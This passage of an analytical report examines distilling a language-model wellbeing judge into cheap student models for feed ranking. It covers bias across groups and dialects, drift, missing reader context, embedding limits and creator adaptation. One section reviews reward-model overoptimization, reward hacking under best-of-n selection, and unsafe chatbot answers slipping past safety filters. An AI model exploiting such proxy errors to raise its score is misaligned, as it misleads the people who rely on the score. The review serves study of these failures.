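Newer studies also report mixed effects. On the same census income data that Lukasik and colleagues used, *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation widened the racial gap in error rates from 0.431 to 0.490 but narrowed the gap by sex from 0.093 to 0.080. The test set had only 2,000 people, and the analysis included racial groups with as few as 20, so a few people could account for the change. For speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training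 Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that distillation narrowed demographic gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons and widened them in four, whereas the harm from pruning fell mainly on groups that were already badly served. But the distilled models made more errors for every group, even where the gaps narrowed.

The study closest to the setting of a social media feed is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which trained small classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on language models' labels had a slightly higher average F1 than those trained on human labels, by up to 0.02. But one of the 22 discussion topics had four to five times its proportionate share of their false alarms, compared with 2.4 times for the classifiers trained on human labels. Leaving that topic out of the test barely changed the F1. A platform that tracked only average F1 would see a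 small improvement, even as it wrongly removed a disproportionate number of posts on that topic.

### Dialects and less common languages

The teacher model already misreads some groups before distillation starts. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on posts in African American Vernacular English. Even the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in these posts than in others, and they detected less joy. GPT-based systems missed joy much more often in posts with many features of the dialect. A wellbeing judge with this fault would score friendly posts in the dialect too low, and a student model that copied it accurately would do the same.

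In the same study, fine-tuning on additional text rich in the dialect made the classifiers fairer without introducing major errors elsewhere. An earlier study, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020), had less reliable results, which depended heavily on how researchers had built the training set. Adding posts will reinforce the classifier's mistakes if those posts have the same mistaken labels.

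*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how 61 chatbot configurations responded to dangerous requests in ten languages, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the less common languages. Refusing a request is a different task from scoring a post, but the result is a good reason to test how well a ranking model works in each language instead of assuming it gets worse as languages get rarer.

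A student model's original training seems to matter more than its distillation data. *Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined languages that were absent from the distillation data. Accuracy at finding the right caption for an image rose by 6.47 points for languages covered in the student's original training and fell by 0.51 points for the others. This difference held regardless of how closely a language was related to those in the distillation data. A platform can therefore do a good deal for its Yoruba or Quechua speakers just by starting from a model already trained on some text in those languages.

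Translation is another source of examples. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and translates safety training data into 13 of them, so that one small classifier can serve all 100. This takes less work than translating the data into every language. But translated English posts describe the harms that English speakers write about, in machine-translated wording, and will not include local slurs or health scares.

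### Small judges on new tasks

A small model trained to grade text can nearly match the model it learned from on familiar kinds of text but do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four such graders, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, was right on 82.4% of its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On multi-turn conversations, which it had not trained on, it scored 48.7%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

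The most revealing test paired a correct answer with a wrong one that was longer or more polished. On the four sets of such pairs, JudgeLM chose correctly between 23% and 47% of the time, which is below chance, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. JudgeLM had apparently learned to favor answers that look good, and its own test set never exposed this because good answers usually do.

Changing the instructions did not help either. When the researchers asked another small judge, Auto-J, to look specifically for toxic content, its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 87.7% under its ordinary instructions. Its training had left it unable to follow the new request. A student model trained on wellbeing judgments could likewise fail to adjust if a platform added "be stricter about gambling" to its prompt.

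These models are old, and narrow training does not always reduce general skill. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) distilled a model for ranking customer-service answers, and its average score on six public ranking tests rose slightly, from 66.09 to 66.58. Large models also have trouble with unfamiliar content. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, compared 22 ranking methods and found that those based on large language models did best on familiar queries but varied in how well they handled new ones.

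Safety classifiers still have trouble with unfamiliar subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested several on harmful requests about finance, medicine and law, with each model's cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. Meta's Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, caught 48% of the harmful financial requests but only 21% of the medical ones, and 36% overall. At those rates, in the example of a million posts, it would catch about 355 harmful posts and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

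Synthetic examples can narrow the gap if developers know in advance which subjects the model will face. InRanker, one of the ranking models in Abdallah and colleagues' comparison, learned from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, partly through artificial queries written for the test collections. Its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, had an average NDCG@10 of 48.5 out of 100 across eight collections, compared with the teacher's 51.4. The loss was again uneven, as the student matched its teacher on encyclopedia entries but trailed by almost six points on a set of hard news searches.

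A platform can also correct a student model after distillation. Shubham and colleagues do this with pairs of good and bad responses, while limiting how much the student's other behaviour can change. For small students distilled from a GPT-2 model, this improved a measure of ethical judgment by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. The gains are modest, and they concern behaviours that someone had already identified as faulty.

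### When the world changes after training

Even a student that learned everything in its training data will become less accurate as content changes. "Gammon" meant ham before it became a British political insult, and a student trained before the change would still classify it as food. New health scares and dangerous challenges appear every month, whether or not anyone is trying to evade the system. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance when hate-speech classifiers were applied to posts from long before or after their training period.

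The size of the drop can be hard to determine because F1 falls when its target becomes rarer, even if the classifier works exactly as before. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The share of hateful posts in the sample also seems to have fallen, from about half in 2017 to 29% in 2022, judging by the scores of one small model that apparently called every post harmless. With unchanged error rates, this shift would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64, so changing language can explain only a small part of the fall.

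Their other experiment avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence contained a recently coined word or a word in a new sense. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, so the verdict should be the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Perspective API, a small specialised classifier, changed its verdict on only 2.9% and was also the most accurate on these sentences. So small models are not always more affected by unfamiliar wording than large ones.

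Adding more rounds of examples that people wrote to fool a small classifier, a popular remedy, did not help it handle posts from different years. Of four versions trained on successive rounds, the one trained on only the first did best, with an average F1 of 0.60, against 0.55 to 0.59 for the later versions. Examples written to trick a model apparently do not prepare it well for what people later write.

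Retraining on recent material works better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. Judges trained on answers from older chatbots all did worse on answers from newer ones. Training on the newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training data, even if newer answers are also harder to grade. For two of the three models, updating an old judge with new answers worked nearly as well as training one from scratch. The updated judges lost little or no accuracy on the older answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so an update has to include new questions too if the judge will be used on them.

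The instructions can change even when the posts stay the same. In *Case as Judge* (2026), researchers added narrow exemptions to a moderation policy. A fine-tuned model's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall (the share of each category it found) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A method that needs no training lost less than two points on each. Engineers can rewrite a judge's prompt in an afternoon, but the student will keep applying the old policy until they relabel the data and retrain it. Relabelling costs little, but a narrow exemption may apply to very few of the posts.

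The same shortage limits how quickly a platform can respond to a new harm. If a dangerous challenge makes up one in 100,000 posts, having the judge score 100,000 random posts a day costs $10 and finds about one example a day, provided the judge recognises the challenge. After two weeks the platform has about 14 examples, and the challenge may be over. Searching for the challenge by name would find hundreds of examples in an hour, but somebody has to know about it first.

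## Context and competing values that a cheap model cannot represent

More examples can help a student detect a rare harm, but not if the judge's score depended on a fact about the reader that the student's input omits. For instance, a post about a strict diet may be mildly useful to most people but dangerous to someone who has had an eating disorder.

### Why the student learns an average

Let T be the judge's score for a post shown to a particular reader, and let x be everything in the student's input. If the student gives the score s, its expected squared error is

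E[(T − s)² | x] = Var(T | x) + (s − E[T | x])²

The first term is the variation in the judge's scores among cases that look identical to the student, and no choice of s can reduce it. The second term is zero when

s(x) = E[T | x]

so the student learns the judge's average score over all those cases. The training loss L given earlier has the same minimum.

Suppose the judge uses a scale from −5 to +5. It scores the dieting post +0.4 for 98% of viewers and −5 for the 2% with a history of eating disorders. A student without that history learns

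0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × (−5) = 0.292

The model gives everyone about +0.29, so the ranker promotes the post to both groups. A billion more examples would only make the estimate of 0.292 more precise. The score would turn negative only if people with such a history made up more than 7.4% of the audience. Training on absolute error would be even worse for them, because the best guess would then be the median, +0.4, which would be the same if they weren't in the data.

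A partial clue helps some vulnerable readers. Suppose the student's input records whether a reader follows any accounts about recovery, and that 60% of people with a history do, compared with 3% of others. Among these followers, 29% have a history, and the student's score falls to about −1.2. For everyone else the score rises to +0.35, so the 40% of vulnerable readers who follow no such account become slightly more likely to see the post.

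The same limit applies to users' requests. Carroll and colleagues note that a request for no political content after 8pm works only if the information about the user is sufficient, so it must include the time.

A judge can also lack the facts it needs. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects safety ratings of chatbot advice. Three leading models answered common questions about health and money, and a judge built on OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Sometimes the judge also received a profile of the person asking, invented by professionals in the field. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). When the judge saw a profile, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable.

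Nobody checked this judge against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. But if a platform labels its training posts without reader profiles, it loses the distinction between readers before distillation starts. The student model could then match the judge perfectly and still promote the dieting post to everyone.

### When the missing fact is a diagnosis

The obvious remedy is to add the reader's history to the student model's input, which requires the platform to store or guess who has had an eating disorder.

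There is a serious case for using people's behaviour on a platform to protect them. The harm from dieting posts falls heavily on a few people, and the platform probably already holds the searches and follows that reveal who they are. An engagement ranker may already be using that behaviour to show them more of these posts. Protecting them is a better reason to use it than increasing engagement, so it makes no sense to ban the first use while allowing the second.

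However, a record made for protection can serve other purposes. An advertiser could use it to sell diet pills, and a thief could use it for blackmail. Turning the record into an embedding does not make it safe. According to *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), firms frequently share embeddings of users and items with outside companies. In its experiments, an attacker could often work out which items the embeddings represented, which could help re-identify users. Some people in recovery would also object to a feed that treats them as patients.

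Guesses about readers can also be wrong, and a wrong guess can be worse than none. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli et al., 2026) describes a Spotify system that writes a short description of each listener's taste for other models to use. In one test, a language model ranked five tracks, only one of which the listener later played. The score, 1 divided by that track's position, averaged 0.656 with no description, 0.776 with the listener's own, and 0.477 with a stranger's. Spotify also instructs the model to avoid sensitive inferences and monitors its output for them. A student model for wellbeing under the same rule could not tell apart the two groups in the dieting example.

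A platform can avoid part of the dilemma by asking users what they want to see. A setting for "less about dieting" gives the student model a usable signal without a diagnosis, and plenty of people who have never been ill would use it. But people in the middle of a relapse may be the least likely to turn it on.

Another option is to flag the post instead of the reader. The judge could score each training post for ten invented readers, one of whom has had an eating disorder. The student would then learn to predict both the average and the lowest of the ten scores from the post alone. For a million posts, the ten million judgments would cost $1,000 at the invented price used earlier. The platform could stop recommending posts whose predicted lowest score is very low to people who had not sought them out.

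Removing the dieting post for everyone requires no health records, but it leaves other readers worse off. If a recipe worth +0.25 to everybody takes its place, the 98% lose 0.15 each and the 2% gain 5.25 each. Averaged over all readers, the loss is 0.147 and the gain is 0.105, so a platform that simply adds up the scores would keep the dieting post. Removing it makes sense if the designers set a limit on such harm, but a student trained only to predict averages cannot represent that limit.

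### One vector per post and one per reader

A student may fail even when its input includes the history. A two-tower model combines the post and the reader only through a dot product. This is enough to reproduce the judge's two scores in the dieting example. Let the reader's vector be (1, h), where h is 1 for someone with a history and 0 for anyone else, and let the post's vector be (0.4, −5.4). The dot product is then 0.4 − 5.4h, which is −5 for someone with a history and 0.4 for anyone else. But readers and posts interact in a great many ways, and the student has to learn them in training.

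Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how many combinations such vectors can represent. Suppose there are n items, and every possible set of k items has to be the top result for some query. Suppose also that the wanted items must outscore the rest by at least 2γ. The number of entries in each vector, d, must then satisfy

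d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a million items and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 need at least 425 entries and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296.

They also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each of its 1,000 questions, such as who likes apples, has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. In a version with 46 descriptions, the best embedding model got fewer than 60% of them into its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions and the questions together, answered every question correctly.

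Vector length is probably not the main reason. Weller and colleagues found that vectors with 12 entries were enough for the 46 descriptions if they set the numbers directly instead of training a model to produce them. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the length needed for nearly the best possible separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. However, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to vectors that were too short, though it tested lengths of only up to 384.

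Learning seems to be the harder part. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the item vectors fixed and searched directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve more than 95% of the right items, but trained models rarely retrieved more than half. On a group of datasets with difficult queries, one model found 98% of the right items for the queries it had trained on and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT it found only 7% for new queries, even though every right item had appeared in training.

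A wellbeing student faces a similar task, because its training data contain only a tiny share of the possible pairs of readers and posts. It could learn that dieting posts are bad for one reader and gambling posts are bad for another, and still fail when the first reader takes up gambling. These tests use search queries instead of reader histories, so they suggest that wellbeing students may fail in this way but don't measure whether they do.

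A single vector also suits some readers better than others. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) found that retrieval got worse as the right answers to a question became less alike. A reader who benefits from recovery memoirs, football results and a cousin's holiday photos has one vector to cover all three.

### Exclusions and combined conditions

Instructions about wellbeing often include exclusions, which embedding models handle badly. The NevIR benchmark uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with two questions per pair, one matching each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both questions, and random guessing passes 25% of the time. A model that ignores the word "not" ranks the same document first both times, so it always fails.

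Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested 16 single-vector models. Fifteen scored below 23%, and the other scored 39%. The best cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and the document together, scored 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77% when it ranked the documents as a list.

Training on the benchmark's own examples raised a single-vector model's score to about 50%, but the improvement did not carry over to a second set of questions with exclusions. The training also made ordinary search worse. Stopping it at a better point lowered the negation score by about one percentage point but left the ordinary search score at 0.20 instead of 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

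That second set contains requests for one thing but not another. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, found that four embedding models put the excluded document in the top five for 73% to 89% of these requests. Naming the unwanted subject had drawn the models toward it. Their remedy is to have a language model write a separate query, q⁻, for the excluded part, and subtract its score:

S(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, q⁻)

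Here s(d, q) is document d's ordinary score for the full request q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for only 39% to 54% of requests, and the share of right answers found there fell by at most 0.6 points. At β = 1, the excluded documents almost disappeared, and many of the right ones disappeared too.

Feeds have the same problem. Spotify's descriptions steered recommendations when a listener asked for more of something, but Fazelnia and colleagues list negation among the descriptions' main limitations. A user who types "nothing about weight loss" could get a vector that points toward weight loss.

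Requests that combine several conditions are also hard to represent. A reader might want posts that are funny or calming, come from friends or neighbours, and aren't about work. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some requests of this form, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions. If a model stores several vectors per item, the total size it needs grows only polynomially.

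They then tested the idea on 50,000 invented clothing products. To keep the comparison fair, they used one model that could produce either a single vector or many for the same text. After training, the many-vector version found about twice as many right answers in its top two, and 62% more in its top 100. Storing many vectors for every post takes more space, though.

A platform does not have to use a two-tower student at every stage. X's ranker already processes a user's history together with the candidate posts, and a wellbeing student with that design could handle a few hundred candidates per request. Ranking would then avoid the limits of a single dot product, but retrieval would still have those limits.

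### The tenth sad post

A student model that scores each post separately gives the tenth sad post in a row the same score as the first, even though reading ten in a row is different from reading one. In an invented example, the first sad post on a screen is worth +0.10 to the reader, and the value falls by 0.02 with each further one, so the sixth is worth nothing and the tenth is worth −0.08. Other available posts are worth +0.05 each.

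The student gives every sad post 0.10, so the ranker fills all ten places with sad posts, and the screen is worth 0.10 in total. The best screen has three sad posts and seven others, and is worth 0.59. The student's score for the first sad post is exactly right, so a fidelity test on single posts would detect no error.

The judge often has no more information than the student. If engineers ask it to score posts one at a time, its labels don't reflect repetition, so the student can't learn about it from them. Carroll and colleagues had their judge rate films one at a time, and they left requests about the whole feed, such as half of one type and half of another, to future work.

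The experiments on real feeds do not provide the missing evidence. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X compared different mixes of posts, so it could not separate the effect of the tenth hostile post from that of the first. Estimating the penalty, set at 0.02 in the example, would therefore require new research.

A platform cannot score every possible screen, because there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten posts from 500. It can instead fill one place at a time and rescore the remaining candidates after each choice. This takes about 5,000 scores per request instead of 500, and the student has to accept the posts already chosen as input. X's ranker does not allow this because it stops candidates from influencing one another.

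The alternative that takes little compute is a rule applied after ranking, like MySky's penalty for repeated topics. A platform could count the sad posts on a screen and lower the score of each additional one. But the platform would need to know which posts are sad, and it can't get that from a single wellbeing score. Limiting harm that builds up over weeks would also require a running count for each reader, and a count of somebody's dieting posts is itself sensitive.

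### Four aims in one number

A single score also does not show why a post is good. Suppose the designers want a feed to support calm, learning, connection with other people, and autonomy (leaving readers free to make up their own minds). The judge scores two posts from 0 to 1 on each aim, and the platform averages each post's scores.

| Post | Calm | Learning | Connection | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
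| Video of a quiet harbour | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A friend's plea to join a protest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The posts tie, and a perfect student gives both 0.5. Suppose a reader who cannot sleep asks for a calmer feed. With a weight of 0.7 on calm and 0.1 on each of the other aims, the harbour post scores 0.74 and the protest post 0.32. Nobody can work out these new scores from two averages of 0.5, so a platform that stored only the average would have to relabel its posts and retrain the student. The average also lets a very good score on one aim make up for a terrible one on another, which the designers may not have intended.

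When asked directly for an overall wellbeing score, the judge still applies weights, but nobody has written them down, and they may differ from one post to the next.

The better design is to distil each aim separately and combine the scores when the feed loads:

W(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ(u) · vₖ(i)

Here vₖ(i) is the student's score for post i on aim k, and wₖ(u) is the weight for user u. One small network can output four numbers with little more computation than it needs for one, and the judge can give four scores in one answer. The platform can then change the weights without retraining, or set a minimum, such as hiding any post that scores below 0.1 on calm. Kim and colleagues' method similarly scores the excluded part of a request separately, so engineers can choose afterwards how strongly to penalise it.

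Jahanbakhsh and colleagues based their value sliders on a psychological theory that describes which values conflict, such as achievement and caring, because a feed cannot promote everything at once. As people adjusted more values, they found it harder to recognise their choices in the feed, but this difficulty eventually levelled off. So a feed with several aims can remain recognisable.

Separate scores require a definition and a fidelity test for each aim, and an error in one score affects some users more than others. If the student scores calm 0.1 too high, the equal-weight total rises by 0.025, but the sleepless reader's total rises by 0.07. Separate scores also do not restore missing facts about the reader, so the student's calm score for the dieting post is still an average over everyone who might see it.

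### Losing the judge's reasons

A language-model judge can explain its score, for example by writing that a post praises fasting and that the reader mentioned being in recovery last month. The student outputs only a number, so a dull post that is slightly good for everybody could get the same +0.29 as the dieting post.

The written reasons help people find mistakes, as they did with the experts' grades at LinkedIn, and readers could use them too. Fazelnia and colleagues point out that a user cannot inspect an embedding or correct a wrong assumption in it, whereas Spotify's listeners can read the description of their taste and send a note such as "more jazz". Similarly, a person whose feed no longer shows posts about food would want to know whether the system has classified them as ill.

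Engineers can keep part of this by training the student to output a short list of reasons, such as "promotes fasting" or "pressures the reader", along with its scores. The list would cover only the reasons the engineers thought to include, and the student could attach the wrong one.

A platform that uses the judge only to answer its few complaints would get fluent explanations of the score the judge would have given, rather than the one the student gave. If the student scored the dieting post +0.29 and the judge would have scored it −5 for this reader, the judge's explanation would justify hiding a post that the feed had just promoted. The platform would have to show both scores to be honest with the reader. Even then, a language model's written reasons may not be what determined its score.

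## Ranking pressure and creators who adapt

A student can match the judge well on a random sample of posts but much less well on the posts users see, even if nobody is trying to exploit the system. Creators who learn what raises the score can then widen the gap. The fourth premise is that the student still matches the judge after ranking selects the posts and creators adapt to the score.

### Why the top post is usually overrated

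Suppose that the student's and the judge's scores each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ = 0.8. Among posts to which the student gives the score s, the judge's average score is ρ · s. If a feed shows the student's favourite out of N posts, then

expected student score = m_N

expected judge score = ρ · m_N

where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from the bell curve.

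| Posts to choose from | Student's score for its favourite | Judge's score for that post | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

The post that the judge would rank first among 1,000 would score 3.24, which is 0.65 higher than the student's top-ranked post. The student's scores are right on average across all 1,000 posts, but a post ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the student's score for it happened to be too high.

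Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win the auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an extreme case in which ten bidders want the same item and only one values it correctly. That bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, if a student model scores one of ten equally good posts accurately and makes random errors on the rest, that post will almost never rank first.

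Engineers can correct the forecast by multiplying every student score by 0.8. The top post then scores 2.59, which matches the judge's score on average. But the posts stay in the same order, so the feed still loses 0.65.

A platform could accept this kind of loss, because the student delivers 80% of the benefit the judge would, and a larger pool still gives a better top post. Both results depend on the errors following a bell curve.

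### When a few errors are very large

Suppose instead that one post in 1,000 contains something that makes the student give it a 5 regardless of merit, and that the judge's average score for such posts is 0. The correlation between the two models falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. But a pool of 1,000 posts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such post, and when it does, one of them will almost always rank first. The expected judge score of the top post drops from 2.59 to 0.95.

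A random test sample of 1,000 posts contains one such post on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. The sample spreads its attention over the whole range of scores, while the feed takes its top post from the extreme end. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true quality of the top item as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

Here Q(u) is the average true quality of items at position u in the distribution of scores, so u = 0.99 means 99% of items score lower. The factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ is the weight that selection puts on each position. With 64 items, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores, and with 1,000 items, nearly all do.

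The effect of a larger pool depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a bell curve, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so a very high score is good evidence of a good item. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error is only slightly rarer than a large one, so an extreme score probably comes from an extreme error, which could have happened to any item. Gui and colleagues proved the following results for items whose true quality has an upper and a lower limit.

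| Errors in the score | True quality of the top item as the pool grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Rises toward the best possible |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and fatter tails) | Rises, then levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average |
| Bell curve, but widest for bad items | Can fall below the average |

The last row may be the most relevant to wellbeing, because student models probably make larger errors on rare harmful posts than on recipes and holiday photos. In one of the simulations where a larger pool eventually made the choice worse, the scores still put about 83% of pairs in the right order. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that scores that follow a bell curve can fail when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

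### Experiments on optimising a learned score

Most of the experimental evidence comes from chatbots. A *reward model* is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the highest-scoring of n answers the chatbot has written, a method called best-of-n. Optimizing too hard for an imperfect reward model's score can make the real quality of the answers fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

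The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgments, they treated the preferences of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preferences. This is very close to distilling a judge into a student. They then used each small model to choose among up to 60,000 answers and scored the winners with the gold model.

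The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

R = d · (α − β · d), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

where α is the initial benefit of selection and β is the damage from overdoing it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The distance d grows slowly, from 1.2 with ten answers to 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. Larger students did better, as did students trained on more labels. Going through the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many labels improved it substantially.

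Bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the student's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the student may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can be worse still, because a chatbot can then earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training, even if developers penalise it for changing much. The paper also examined two open reward models, and their scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. One was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, and Gui and colleagues later found that a Starling model of that size picked programs badly. They also found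 that the spread of a model's highest scores was a poor guide to whether it would fail, so a test has to compare high scores with true quality.

Their results on real data suggest that outright failure is uncommon. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using questions with a known right answer and 32 candidate answers each. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as likely to be right as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. For three of the models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one less often than picking at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Rank accuracy, a standard overall measure, predicted the problem cases about as well as a test of the top scores did. An overall measure can therefore sometimes reveal a fault among the top-scoring answers, although in principle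 it can also miss one.

More training data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Each student then chose among as many as 8,192 answers per question. The largest gain from this selection, as measured by the large model, grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A platform that distils scores gets more information from each label than a preference between two answers provides, so these figures may not transfer, but they are a reason not to assume that another million labels will solve the problem.

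Many feeds also filter out harmful posts before ranking the rest, and the two steps can interact badly. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), a chatbot wrote 256 answers to each of 714 dangerous requests. A safety model removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected one of those that remained. A second safety classifier then checked the selected answers. With one reward model, the unsafe share of selected answers rose from 9.1% with a single answer per request to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model and the same answers, it fell to 6.8%.

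The filter was identical in both cases, so the difference came from how highly each reward model rated the unsafe answers that got through. A platform that tests its feed's filter and wellbeing student separately therefore cannot assume they will be safe together, because a harmful post that gets past the filter matters much more if the student scores it highly.

### From chatbots to feeds

Findings about best-of-n selection apply fairly directly to feeds, because a feed ranker also chooses from a finished pool, the posts people have already written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can return only what the pool already contains, so its chance of finding a rare flaw depends on how common the flaw is and how many items the pool holds.

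A feed also applies less ranking pressure than the experiments do, partly because it shows many posts instead of one. In the bell-curve example, the ten highest-scoring posts out of 500 have an average student score of about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for the top post. The wellbeing score is also usually only one term in the ranking formula. If it counts equally with an unrelated engagement score, the top post out of 1,000 has an expected student wellbeing score of 2.29 and an expected judge score of 1.83. That gap of 0.46 is smaller than the 0.65 expected when ranking by the student's wellbeing score alone, but the reader also gets less of the benefit.

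Unlike ranking, training a chatbot changes the answers available to score. The chatbot produces more and more of whatever scores well, including types of answer that were rare or absent at the start. A feed's ranker cannot change which posts exist within a single request, but over months creators can respond to it by writing more of what gets shown. Findings about training therefore become relevant to feeds over that longer period.

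The chatbot experiments may well understate what happens when creators adapt to the ranking. Wachi and colleagues' theory assumes independently written answers, and they suggest that systems that repeatedly steer new answers toward high scores could amplify errors further. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation, because their chatbots were not capable enough for it, but people who make a living from social media are.

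### How creators learn what a score rewards

Creators can adapt to the ranking code without seeing it, because they can see how many people viewed each post and imitate whatever did well. Some will never think about the algorithm, but if their usual style happens to score highly, they gain followers and imitators.

This can happen quickly. In the earlier example, the student overrates one post in 1,000. If creators copy the feature responsible so readily that the odds of a new post having it double every month, then after two months only about one post in 250 has it, but a pool of 1,000 posts has a 98% chance of containing at least one. The student's error then determines the top position almost every time. After ten months, about half of all posts have the feature.

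Adaptation is good for readers if the score rewards something that helps them. If a student model gives high scores to respectful argument, and creators respond by arguing more respectfully, the designers have got what they wanted. Adaptation becomes a problem when the score rewards features that merely accompany good posts. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be long. A model may learn to reward length, and an author can then raise the score by writing more without adding information.

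The best-documented cases in feeds involve predicted replies. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reports that a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author then answered counted as much as 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that people could use such information to manipulate the system.

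Advice for creators soon followed X's ranking weights. According to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, creators in 2023 saw answering their own commenters as a "cheat code" for reaching more people, but by 2026 the tactic had become "a trap". *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes further advice based on X's more recent disclosures. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that in September X also expanded a report that lets users see possible restrictions on their posts. Creators have a fair claim to know why their posts disappear, but the same information shows them what to change.

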